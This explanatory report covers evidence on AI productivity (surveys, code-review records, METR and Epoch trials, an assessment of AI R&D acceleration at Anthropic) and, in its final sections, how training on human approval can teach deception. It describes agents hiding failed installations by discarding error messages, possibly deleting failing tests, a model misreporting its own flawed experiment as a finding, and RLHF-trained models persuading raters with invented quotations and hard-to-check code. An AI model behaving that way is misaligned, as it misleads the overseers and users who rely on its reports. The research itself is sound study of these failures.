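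The survey's main weakness is that recipients had to guess which work AI had made. BetterUp writes that employees "believe" they have received workslop and estimate that it makes up 15.4% of the work they receive. Recipients may blame a chatbot for a colleague's own bad writing, or fail to notice that AI helped with an excellent report. Because workslop is bad by definition, counting it can't show whether AI-assisted work as a whole saves recipients time or takes more of it.

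The estimate of two hours per incident also doesn't account for the time people would have spent fixing careless work written without AI. If a rushed human draft would have taken an hour and a half to fix, AI added only half an hour. BetterUp, like many sponsors of workplace surveys, sells a remedy for the problem it measured.

The survey is better evidence of how recipients feel about the people who send them such work. More than half said receiving it annoyed them, and about half thought the sender was less creative, capable or reliable, according to Fortune (2025). These reactions can damage a working relationship even when the recipient is wrong to think the sender used AI.

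### More code and longer reviews

Few offices record how long people spend reading each other's reports, but many software companies keep detailed records of code reviews. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used such records to follow work from the first lines of code to the finished product at 718 firms. The data come from Jellyfish, which sells software for analysing engineering teams' work. They cover about 300 million events from January 2021 to March 2026, including code changes, completed tasks and calendar entries.

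Firms adopted AI coding tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare firms that had adopted them with firms that hadn't yet or never did. Suppose one firm gives its developers an agent in January and a similar firm waits until July. By June, the first firm is merging 30% more changes than before, and the second is merging 8% more. The second firm's growth is an estimate of what would have happened at the first without the agent, so the agent could explain about 22 percentage points of the first firm's growth. Economists call this a staggered difference-in-differences design.

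The comparison is fair only if the firms would otherwise have followed similar paths. Chen and Stratton think this is plausible because the time firms take for legal approval, security checks and small trials varies widely, for reasons that probably have little to do with how fast they are growing. But expanding firms may hurry these steps.

| | After adopting AI assistants | After adopting AI agents |
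|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% | +23% |
| Finished tasks and projects | No clear change | No clear change |

Assistants suggest code while a developer types, or answer questions in a chat. Of their three effects on coding, only the rise in commits was statistically significant. Agents had larger effects, all of them statistically significant.

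Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting completed tasks and projects in Jira, a program that teams use to track their work. A task counts as complete once its code is in use. Both counts rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but the increases could easily be due to chance, and the results rule out an increase of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton also used machine learning to predict how long each task would take an engineer, and found no sign that tasks had become bigger. At best, finished work rose about half as much as pull requests did. They found no significant change in employment, so firms didn't clearly manage with fewer people either, although the results don't rule out a fall of up to 13.8% in the number of engineers.

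Chen and Stratton trace much of the shortfall to reviewers. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. This can cancel out the gains from writing code faster. Suppose a team's developers write ten changes a day and its reviewers can handle ten. If an agent helps the developers write thirteen, the team still finishes only ten. If each change also takes 10% longer to review, the team finishes about nine, while its developers can truthfully say they are writing code 30% faster.

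Review times can include waiting in a queue, so a longer review doesn't necessarily mean more reading. The additional comments and revisions are better evidence that reviewers had more to do. But reviews may not explain the whole shortfall. Some teams may have used agents to tidy up old code without creating a Jira task for it, and others may not have planned any more features than usual. And if finished work really did increase by, say, 8%, most software companies would welcome it.

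Other researchers have found a similar drop between code written and software released. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) summarises work by Demirer, Musolff and Yang on more than 100,000 developers who use GitHub. It reports that by the time developers had progressed to autonomous agents, their commits had risen by 180%, but the number of projects had risen by 50% and releases by 30%. Releases per commit therefore fell by more than half. The 30% rise in releases is still substantial, and larger than any gain in Chen and Stratton's measures of output. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, attributes this kind of drop to the steps after coding, which people still lead.

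Faros AI, which sells tools for analysing software teams, compared more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) reports that teams which used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests and completed 21% more tasks. Review times were 91% longer, but the average pull request was 154% larger, so reviewers may have spent about a quarter less time on each line, and the longer reviews weren't necessarily more careful. Bug counts were 9% higher. Teams chose how much to use AI, so some of these differences may have existed before they started using it.

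The O'Reilly article also cites data from CircleCI, whose software automatically builds and tests code. Activity across its customers rose by 59%, while activity on the median team's main branch, the shared version of the code that normally goes to users, fell by 7%. The two figures may describe different teams, since a few very busy ones could account for much of the overall rise. The article also quotes Fiona Fung, a director of engineering on Anthropic's Claude Code team, which uses AI heavily itself. She said in June 2026 that writing code rarely slowed the team down any more, but that checking, reviewing and securing it now did.

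### Code that passes its tests

Longer reviews don't show whether the code needed the extra attention. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes a more direct check. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents for the open-source projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. The agents ran on five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and were trying to solve problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that takes real requests for fixes and uses automated tests to decide whether a solution works.

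METR's main results concern the changes that had passed those tests. The maintainers reviewed these changes on GitHub much as they would in real life, and said whether they would accept each one or ask for more work. METR paid the maintainers by the hour, with a bonus if other maintainers judged their reviews to be high quality.

METR also mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had originally accepted. This time the maintainers accepted only 68% of them, compared with between a third and a half of the AI changes that had passed the tests, depending on the model.

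METR divided the maintainers' acceptance rates by 68% to allow for their strictness, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. After this adjustment, models scored an average of 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the automated tests. METR concludes that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

Some of the rejected changes didn't properly fix the problem, and others fixed it but broke something else. Many had poor "code quality", such as being long-winded or ignoring the project's conventions. The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than its predecessor, but the maintainers also found more cases where its code passed and still didn't do its job. With Claude 4 Opus, more of the failures were only about quality. GPT-5 was considerably worse on quality than the Anthropic models.

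The gap looks even bigger when measured by task length. METR estimated how long a person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. METR is confident that the tests overstate this figure by a lot, but less confident about the exact numbers, because the benchmark contains too narrow a range of task lengths.

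A rejected change can still be useful if a developer can fix it in a few minutes, for example by renaming some variables. METR therefore also asked the maintainers how close each change was to being acceptable. Even when METR counted every change rated more than 80% of the way there as a success, the models scored only about half as high as they had on the tests, which suggests that most of the rejected changes had more than minor problems.

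The agents had only one attempt, though, whereas a human developer would normally read the reviewer's comments and try again. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and thinks that better instructions could solve many of the problems. But each new attempt would also need another review. A developer who counts only their own time might think a second attempt takes almost no work.

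### Work judged by an employer's standard

The newest model in METR's study dates from 2025. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a November 2026 test in which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six current models real tasks from its own work. None of the models met the standard Epoch sets for employees, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

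Epoch's October test of slightly older models shows what Epoch expects. It had 11 tasks, covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and experiment design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, and had its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

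In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe how Epoch judged AI models' work against lists of requirements that it would also apply to an employee's work. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have needed them to meet 100% before handing over a task entirely. Hong and colleagues warn against reading 65% as most of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the hard ones.

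GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. This error would have been particularly easy to miss for a colleague who read only the write-up, because finding it meant checking how the experiment was set up. Other faults were obvious at a glance. Claude Fable 5.1 produced a graph too cluttered to follow, despite having plenty of examples of Epoch's style, while a staff designer made a simple one.

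A draft that falls short of the employee standard can still be useful, because correcting it may take less time than doing the task from scratch. If the draft can't be fixed, the employee loses the time spent checking it. Hong and colleagues accept that such drafts can help, but scores like theirs don't measure how long the corrections take. Eleven tasks at one research group are also a small sample of office work, and Epoch's taste in graphs may be stricter than most.

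### Are recipients biased against AI?

Recipients may judge work more harshly because they believe AI made it. Suppose readers give AI-written reports 6 out of 10 when they don't know who wrote them and 5 when they do, but give human-written reports 7 either way. The gap is two points when readers know the source, but only one of those points is due to the reports themselves.

People seem to hold AI use against the person who used it, as Atlassian found in an experiment with identical pieces of writing. This could explain some of the irritation in the workslop survey, though recipients may instead have suspected AI because they already disliked the report. Atlassian's results on the writer's character also don't establish that readers would find more mistakes or take longer to read.

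METR's study is a better test, because the maintainers knew that people had written some of the changes but not which ones. METR acknowledges that the maintainers could sometimes have guessed from the style, or recognised a human change that their project had accepted years earlier. If they did, prejudice could have widened the difference between the acceptance rates for human and AI changes, most likely through judgements of code quality, which leave the most room for taste. Prejudice is a less convincing explanation when a maintainer complains that the code doesn't fix the bug.

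AI work doesn't always do badly when reviewers don't know its source. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 came very close to matching humans on the benchmark GDPval, where professionals compared AI and human work without knowing which was which. The contrast with AI's worse reception elsewhere can't be used to measure how prejudiced recipients are, because the tasks, models and decisions were different. The GDPval judges chose between finished pieces of work, while a maintainer has to decide whether to put a change into a project and maintain it afterwards.

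Epoch's staff were assessing whether AI could do their own jobs, which could have given them a more personal reason to be harsh. But they removed a basic chart-making task from the October test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. They probably wouldn't have disclosed this if they were determined to prove themselves irreplaceable.

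Suspicion could also have lengthened the reviews in Chen and Stratton's data, if reviewers read more slowly when they knew that a colleague used an agent. Their employers would lose the time whether or not the suspicion was justified. But if it wasn't, reviews wouldn't return to their old length when the code improved until reviewers had learned to trust it. Some extra suspicion may be sensible, since much of the code in METR's study passed its tests but wasn't acceptable.

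## Are measured figures more reliable than people's judgments?

This report has so far checked people's beliefs about AI against logged hours, test results and counts of finished tasks, but these figures can also mislead. A trial can miss the people or tasks that AI helps most. Logged hours can include time a developer spent on something else. A company that wants better software can end up counting lines of code instead. METR had problems with missing tasks and unreliable time records when it tried to repeat its early-2025 trial with newer tools.

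### A trial that some developers didn't want to join

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the new trial, which began in August 2025. METR again decided at random whether developers could use AI on each task they had listed. Ten of the 57 developers had taken part in the first trial, and METR recruited the other 47 from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. The developers had a median of ten years' experience and worked on more than 800 tasks. METR paid them $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first trial.

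| Group | Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-2025 trial | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Later trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Later trial, new recruits | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

On these figures, a task that takes two hours without AI would take the returning developers about 98 minutes with it and the new recruits about 115. But both of the later intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group. Some people online nevertheless presented the −18% as a finding that AI now makes developers 18% more productive. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, points out that METR did not say this. The figure comes from only ten developers, and METR considered the data too compromised to give a reliable result.

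The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. An increasing share told METR that they wouldn't want to do half their work without it, even for $50 an hour on tasks they had chosen. One developer from the first trial felt "torn" about returning because they wanted to help but also enjoyed using AI. The trial was therefore missing some of the developers who expected the most from AI.

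Of the developers who did take part, 30% to 50% said in METR's surveys that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand, because losing the coin toss and having to do it without AI would have been so painful.

METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on how much AI helped these developers. It calls the trial "only very weak evidence" of how much more AI was helping developers by early 2026. It attributes most of the selection to developers' rising expectations of AI, but accepts that the pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed, since some developers might do tedious work only at the higher rate.

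### How missing tasks distort the result

Suppose a group of developers has 100 tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI cuts the time by 5% on 60 of them and by 50% on the other 40. The developers submit all of the first 60 to a trial but may hold back some of the other 40.

| Tasks in the trial | Hours by hand | Hours with AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 100 | 77 | 23% |
| 80 (half of the 40 withheld) | 80 | 67 | 16% |
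| 60 (all of the 40 withheld) | 60 | 57 | 5% |

The true average saving is 23%, but if the developers withhold half of the tasks that AI helps most, the trial's estimate is about 16%. Randomisation doesn't correct this, because it makes the tasks done with AI resemble those done by hand, but both sets come from the 80 tasks that the developers were willing to submit. A trial ten times as large would still give an estimate of about 16%, with a narrower confidence interval.

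A developer who told METR that the trial was underestimating AI would be right, and would know why, because only the developers knew what they had held back. But they could still be wrong about how much. Someone who mainly remembered the 40 best tasks might say that AI cuts their working time by 50%, which is further from 23% than the trial's figure is.

The distortion in METR's trial may have been smaller than in this example. The 30% to 50% figure is the share of developers who withheld at least one task, so the share of tasks withheld could be much lower. METR thinks selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. But the missing developers probably include the heaviest users of AI, whom many people most want to know about.

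*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) used METR's published data to estimate how much might be missing. AI reduced task time by about 6% across the whole sample, by 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that it would save more than an hour, and by 5% on the rest. Developers therefore seem to have had some idea of which tasks suited AI, as they did in the first trial. The evidence is fairly weak, though, because TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly for the larger difference it produced and did not calculate the uncertainty.

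TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing, and that they resembled those in the data with the largest gains. This raised the estimated speedup to about 20%. TFD chose these assumptions to favour a large effect, and doesn't present the result as a best guess. But even these assumptions could be too cautious, since they rely on the tasks that developers did submit. The developer who avoided 20-hour tasks that AI could do in two hours described a saving of 90%, while the largest estimated saving for any developer in TFD's analysis was 25%.

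Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one developer finished none of them. If developers abandon the hardest of these tasks, the ones they complete will be easier than average, which makes working without AI look faster than it is.

Developers also said that the quality of their work depended on whether they could use AI. They might write more tests or fuller documentation for the same task in one case than in the other, and comparing completion times would not show this difference in useful work. METR judged these problems to be less serious than the missing people and tasks.

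### When the clock no longer tracks the work

Developers who did unrelated work while an agent ran could log either only the time they spent on the task themselves or the total time from start to finish. In the invoice example, the task took an hour by hand, and these two times were 10 and 25 minutes, so the saving would be 83% or 58%. If half the developers in a trial used each method, the average saving would be about 71%, which isn't correct under either definition.

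Automatic records would help measure the time people spend, but not the time they would have spent without AI. In a study of its staff's use of Claude Code, METR used a language model to estimate from 5,305 transcripts how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. It compared these figures with estimates of the time staff had actually spent.

Using a language model to estimate how long engineers would take without AI is cheaper than paying people to do the work by hand, and nobody has to give up AI. But half of the comparison is still an estimate, now made by the model instead of the user. If the model overestimates how long engineers take, the results could be too high, even though they may look like measurements because a program produced them from records.

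### Counting code instead of results

Instead of timing work, companies can count output, such as lines of code, merged changes, or tokens (the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes). Of these, token counts are the least closely related to what a company wants. An agent that fails four times before fixing a bug will usually use more tokens than one that fixes it immediately, so a team's token use can rise because its agents are struggling.

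Lines of code are closer to a result, but estimating useful work from them requires many assumptions. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) notes that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of a researcher's job, but argues that the figure is still informative. If the new code is as good as the old and no wordier, all the standard economic models Kwa tried imply that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's total output. Others at METR disagree.

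A simplified calculation, which isn't Kwa's, shows how much the answer depends on the assumptions. Suppose the value of research is

V = C^w × R^(1 − w)

where C is the amount of code, R is everything else that goes into the research, and w is how much code matters. If C rises eightfold and R stays the same, V rises by a factor of 8^w. With w at a half, as in METR's example of the engineer who writes documents and pull requests, the value rises 2.8 times. With w at a quarter, it rises 1.7 times. If code matters half as much as the whole but agents write two lines where a person would have written one, the useful code has only quadrupled, and the value doubles. Nobody can tell which of these is right by counting lines more carefully.

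Merged changes are a better measure than raw lines of code because they have already passed some kind of review. But the number of merged changes can rise while the amount of finished work doesn't, as Chen and Stratton found after firms adopted agents. It can also stay the same when an AI system's usefulness changes. For example, a US export-control order cut off access to Claude Fable 5 from 12 June until 1 July 2026, and developers who had been using it in Claude Code mostly went back to an older model, Opus 4.8.

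Yining Hua of Harvard used the interruption as a natural experiment, an event that changes people's circumstances much as a researcher might deliberately. According to Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated article about Hua's paper, the rate at which developers merged changes barely moved. Five model upgrades in 2026 also produced no reliable rise. Adopting a coding agent at all made a much bigger difference.

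The newer model may have added little to these developers' work. But they could also have merged as many changes as before by spending longer on each one, or by putting off the hard ones for two and a half weeks. If review speed already limited how many changes were merged, the developers could have lost several hours a week to a worse model without merging fewer changes. So a developer who complained about losing Fable 5 might have had good reason to, even though the count didn't change.

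### Giving everyone the same task

Researchers can stop developers withholding tasks by choosing the task for them. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), by Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud, describes a pilot in which every participant had to speed up the same script for fine-tuning, which means giving an existing AI model further training. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and each participant had eight hours of active working time.

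People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to achieve what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast (8 ÷ 4.4).

This design avoids several of the earlier trial's problems. Participants couldn't withhold the tasks that suited AI best, and none of them had to work without AI, so enthusiasts had less reason to refuse to take part. Counting only active human time leaves out the hours when an agent runs by itself. Participants were trying to improve the script's running time, so METR could measure that directly instead of using lines of code as a substitute.

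The pilot can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. Suppose people working without AI would have needed six hours to reach the level that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight. Opus 4.6 would then have slowed people down, and Fable 5 would have saved them about a quarter of their time. If they would have needed 24 hours, Opus 4.6 would have made them three times as fast and Fable 5 more than five times. The pilot's result would be 1.8 in both cases.

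A speedup of 1.8 also doesn't measure how much better the final script was. The first few improvements to a slow program are usually the largest, and later ones can take hours and make little difference. If the Opus 4.6 group spent its last three hours cutting the running time from 21 minutes to 20, reaching 20 minutes much sooner would save a lot of working time but might hardly matter to whoever runs the script.

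The pilot and Hua's study seem to give conflicting results on whether Fable 5 is much more useful than its predecessors, but they made different comparisons. Hua's study compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.8, a later model than the Opus 4.6 used in the pilot, so its developers saw a smaller difference. The pilot's task, speeding up a script, also gave the agent a clear score to work towards, and no colleague had to approve each step. On an ordinary product, a better model might help just as much with the coding, but the change might still have to wait for a reviewer. One task is too little evidence to settle this, and METR presents the study as a pilot of the method.

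### Combining evidence inside an AI company

Anthropic wants to know how much AI is speeding up its whole research programme, which a trial of a single task could not establish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) instead combined benchmark scores, training compute (the computing power used to train models), staff numbers, employee surveys and interviews with about 15 employees. The assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

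| What the figure describes | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment of how fast Anthropic's models are improving, compared with March 2024–October 2025 | About 2 times | 1.3 to 3 would not surprise METR |
| Growth in benchmark scores since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% confidence interval) |
| The same, under other ways of analysing the scores | | 1.1 to 2.9 |
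| The same, including other companies' models | 1.4 times | |
| Anthropic staff's informal reports of how much AI speeds up their own work | About 12 times | |

For the measured part, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. A rate of 1.9 means the models improved about as much in one year as they previously would have in almost two. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the estimate had been about 1.7 before METR included newer internal models, so anyone limited to public models would have seen a smaller acceleration.

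The choice of models and methods affects the figure more than the confidence interval suggests. The figure is lower when METR includes other companies. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR also notes that progress in the earlier period could have been unusually slow, and that Anthropic's models are nearing the maximum score on many tests. The tests mostly involve well-specified tasks, so progress on messier work could be faster or slower.

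Benchmark scores don't show why progress sped up. METR used records of training compute to rule out faster growth in compute as the cause. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but says this is substantially uncertain. In interviews, researchers said AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though they described "signs of life".

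The staff's own estimates are six times as high as METR's, but staff were describing their own work and METR was describing the progress of the models. The difference is therefore not necessarily a gap between estimate and measurement. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains how both figures could be right. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

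Models improve through more training compute and better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra puts the required speedup in algorithms at 2 to 3 times, allowing for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration is due to AI. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two are equally important and only labour speeds up, then

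speedup in algorithms = √(speedup in labour)

so labour would have to speed up by between 2² and 3², or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this to about 10 because researchers use up the easy discoveries first and need more and more effort to keep up the pace.

Ten is close to the 12 that staff reported, but it doesn't independently confirm their figure. If labour mattered twice as much as experiments, the same formula would use a power of 1.5 instead of 2, and the required speedup would be only about 3 to 5 times before Cotra's final adjustment. The calculation does show that a doubling of progress isn't enough to prove the staff wrong.

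There are other reasons to doubt the staff's figure. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says such surveys may mostly capture a general impression, whatever definition of productivity they use. It suggests having a third party survey or interview employees, managers and leaders instead.

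Outsiders can't check much of METR's case because Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers. According to Cotra, METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI were also redacted, so the 80% figure was published without the argument for it.

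Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published benchmarks do. That may be true, but METR also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to weigh it. Readers have to trust METR's judgment about data they can't see. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the work but no other payment. METR acknowledged, however, that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

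The exact number matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to research. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said that exceeding two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

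Cotra thinks METR's later assessment shows that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. However, an estimate of 1.9 with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 means the true value could be on either side of it. People therefore still have to judge whether the company has reached it, which includes deciding which past period to compare with and how much of the acceleration to credit to AI.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends tracking several measures at once, including staff surveys, records of how researchers spend their time, and randomised trials, because each can make up for weaknesses in the others. This works best when the measures have different weaknesses, since a survey and an interview with the same enthusiastic researcher could easily contain the same mistake. Chan and colleagues also suggest that companies could share commercially sensitive figures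 with outside auditors or government officials instead of publishing them. A second group of auditors with access to Anthropic's data could then test whether METR's estimate depends on METR's own choices.

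## What happens when people's approval becomes the training signal?

When an AI company trains a model on people's ratings, the model learns to produce more of whatever people rated highly, so mistakes in the ratings change the model. By contrast, a manager who overrates an AI system may pay for licences the team doesn't need, but the system stays the same. The best-known method of training on ratings is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which companies have used to train ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, among others.

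### From comparisons to rewards

RLHF starts with a model that can already write reasonable responses. Raters see two responses to the same request and choose the better one. The company uses many of these choices to train a second model, the *reward model*, which gives any response a score that predicts how much people will like it. The AI system then writes responses to many requests, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring responses more likely. The reward model replaces the raters at this stage because paying people to judge every response would cost too much.

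Reward models usually rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of responses A and B. If the scores are equal, the formula gives a 50% chance that a rater will choose A. Suppose 100 raters compare two fixes for the invoice bug, and 70 prefer A. To match that result, A's score must exceed B's by ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. A 90% preference would need a difference of about 2.2. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every score would leave the probabilities unchanged.

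The 0.85 is the same whatever made the 70 raters choose A. They may have noticed that B puts the wrong date on some invoices, or they may have liked A's tidy summary. Suppose raters choose the fix with the tidier summary 70% of the time when both fixes are equally good. When one fix is faulty and the summaries are similar, they choose the correct fix only 60% of the time, because few of them notice the fault. The tidy summary is worth 0.85 points and correctness about 0.41. If the two effects add up, a faulty fix with a tidy summary scores 0.44 points more than a correct fix with a messy one, and training will favour the faulty fix.

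In this example, the reward model predicts the raters' choices perfectly. More raters of the same kind would make the estimates of 0.85 and 0.41 more precise, but the faulty fix would still win.

### Errors that raters can't see

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out mathematically what RLHF teaches a system when raters see only part of what it did, a condition they call *partial observability*. In their main example, an AI agent installs software on a user's computer, and the rater judges its work from a log. The agent can add a short instruction that discards error messages, so that a failed installation leaves nothing in the log, as if the agent had never tried.

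An example with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a rater values a skipped installation at 0, a failure with a visible error message at −2, and a hidden failure at −3, because someone will have to discover it later. An empty log could mean either a skipped installation or a hidden failure. If the rater thinks the chance of a hidden failure is 20%, they would value the empty log at 0.2 × (−3), or −0.6. That is 1.4 points better than the visible failure, so by the Bradley–Terry formula they would prefer the empty log about 80% of the time, even when it hides a failure. A rater who could see the hidden failure would prefer it to the visible one only 27% of the time. With these values, raters would stop favouring the empty log only if they thought the chance of a hidden failure was at least two-thirds.

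In general, standard RLHF in this setting trains a system to maximise how good its work looks, given what raters see and believe. If G is the true value of what the system did, and G_obs is the value a rater would expect after seeing part of it, the rater's overestimate is

E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)

and the underestimate, E⁻, is max(0, G − G_obs). Lang and colleagues describe two ways for training to go wrong. In "deceptive inflation", the system looks better than it otherwise would while increasing the average overestimate, as when it hides errors. In "overjustification", it reduces the average underestimate but does less valuable work. They compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard they worked, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next. An agent could do the same by filling the log with details that nobody wants, because a distrustful rater would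 otherwise assume it had done nothing.

Under certain assumptions, the trained system provably shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both when compared with a truly best system. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees, and that the rater chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, using the value they expect given their beliefs. It also assumes that the company collects unlimited comparisons, treats raters as having seen everything, and trains the system until it does as well as possible on the resulting reward. Finally, the trained system must not be truly the best, and the truly best system it is compared with must not do best on the reward.

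Real raters also get tired and make careless mistakes, so Lang and colleagues expect practical problems to be at least as bad. But no company has unlimited comparisons or trains a system perfectly, and the theorem doesn't establish how large the loss will be. The theorem also depends on raters not knowing how the agent usually behaves. A rater who knew exactly how often the agent hid failures, and reasoned perfectly, could correct for this. But the agent's behavior changes during training, so raters would have to keep updating their estimates.

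The argument applies to much of the office work people do with AI. A rater who sees only the finished pull request for the invoice fix can't tell whether the agent just ran the tests or also deleted one that failed.

### An experiment with misled raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on people's approval makes a model better at convincing them that its wrong answers are right. The study used small models, versions of Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder, on two tasks with known correct answers.

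In the first task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but the passages averaged 5,000 tokens, which would take perhaps 15 minutes to read. In the second task, the model wrote a short program, and ten computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

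Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for the reading task, one trained on people's verdicts on similar questions and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare responses from different models. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the raters, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

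| Task and reward | Change in share of answers raters approved | Raters' wrong verdicts, before → after training | Wrong answers that raters accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

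The models barely became more accurate, but raters approved more of their answers. After the models were trained with the task-specific reward model, raters misjudged their answers more than half the time. Raters spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't putting in less effort.

The trained reading model invented statistics and quotations that sounded more relevant than those it invented before training. The programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to check by reading, so raters had to rely on tests they wrote themselves. In one example, its program passed all of the rater's tests but only 27% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program passed 58% of the benchmark's tests, but the rater could easily see what was wrong with it.

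Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later examined the experiment's code and found serious problems. During training, the program cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens. When the researchers had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, it judged that about 86% to 88% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't receive any of the passage. Training therefore rewarded answers without checking them against the passage, and the model usually lacked the information to work out the right one, so it could learn little except how to sound convincing. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

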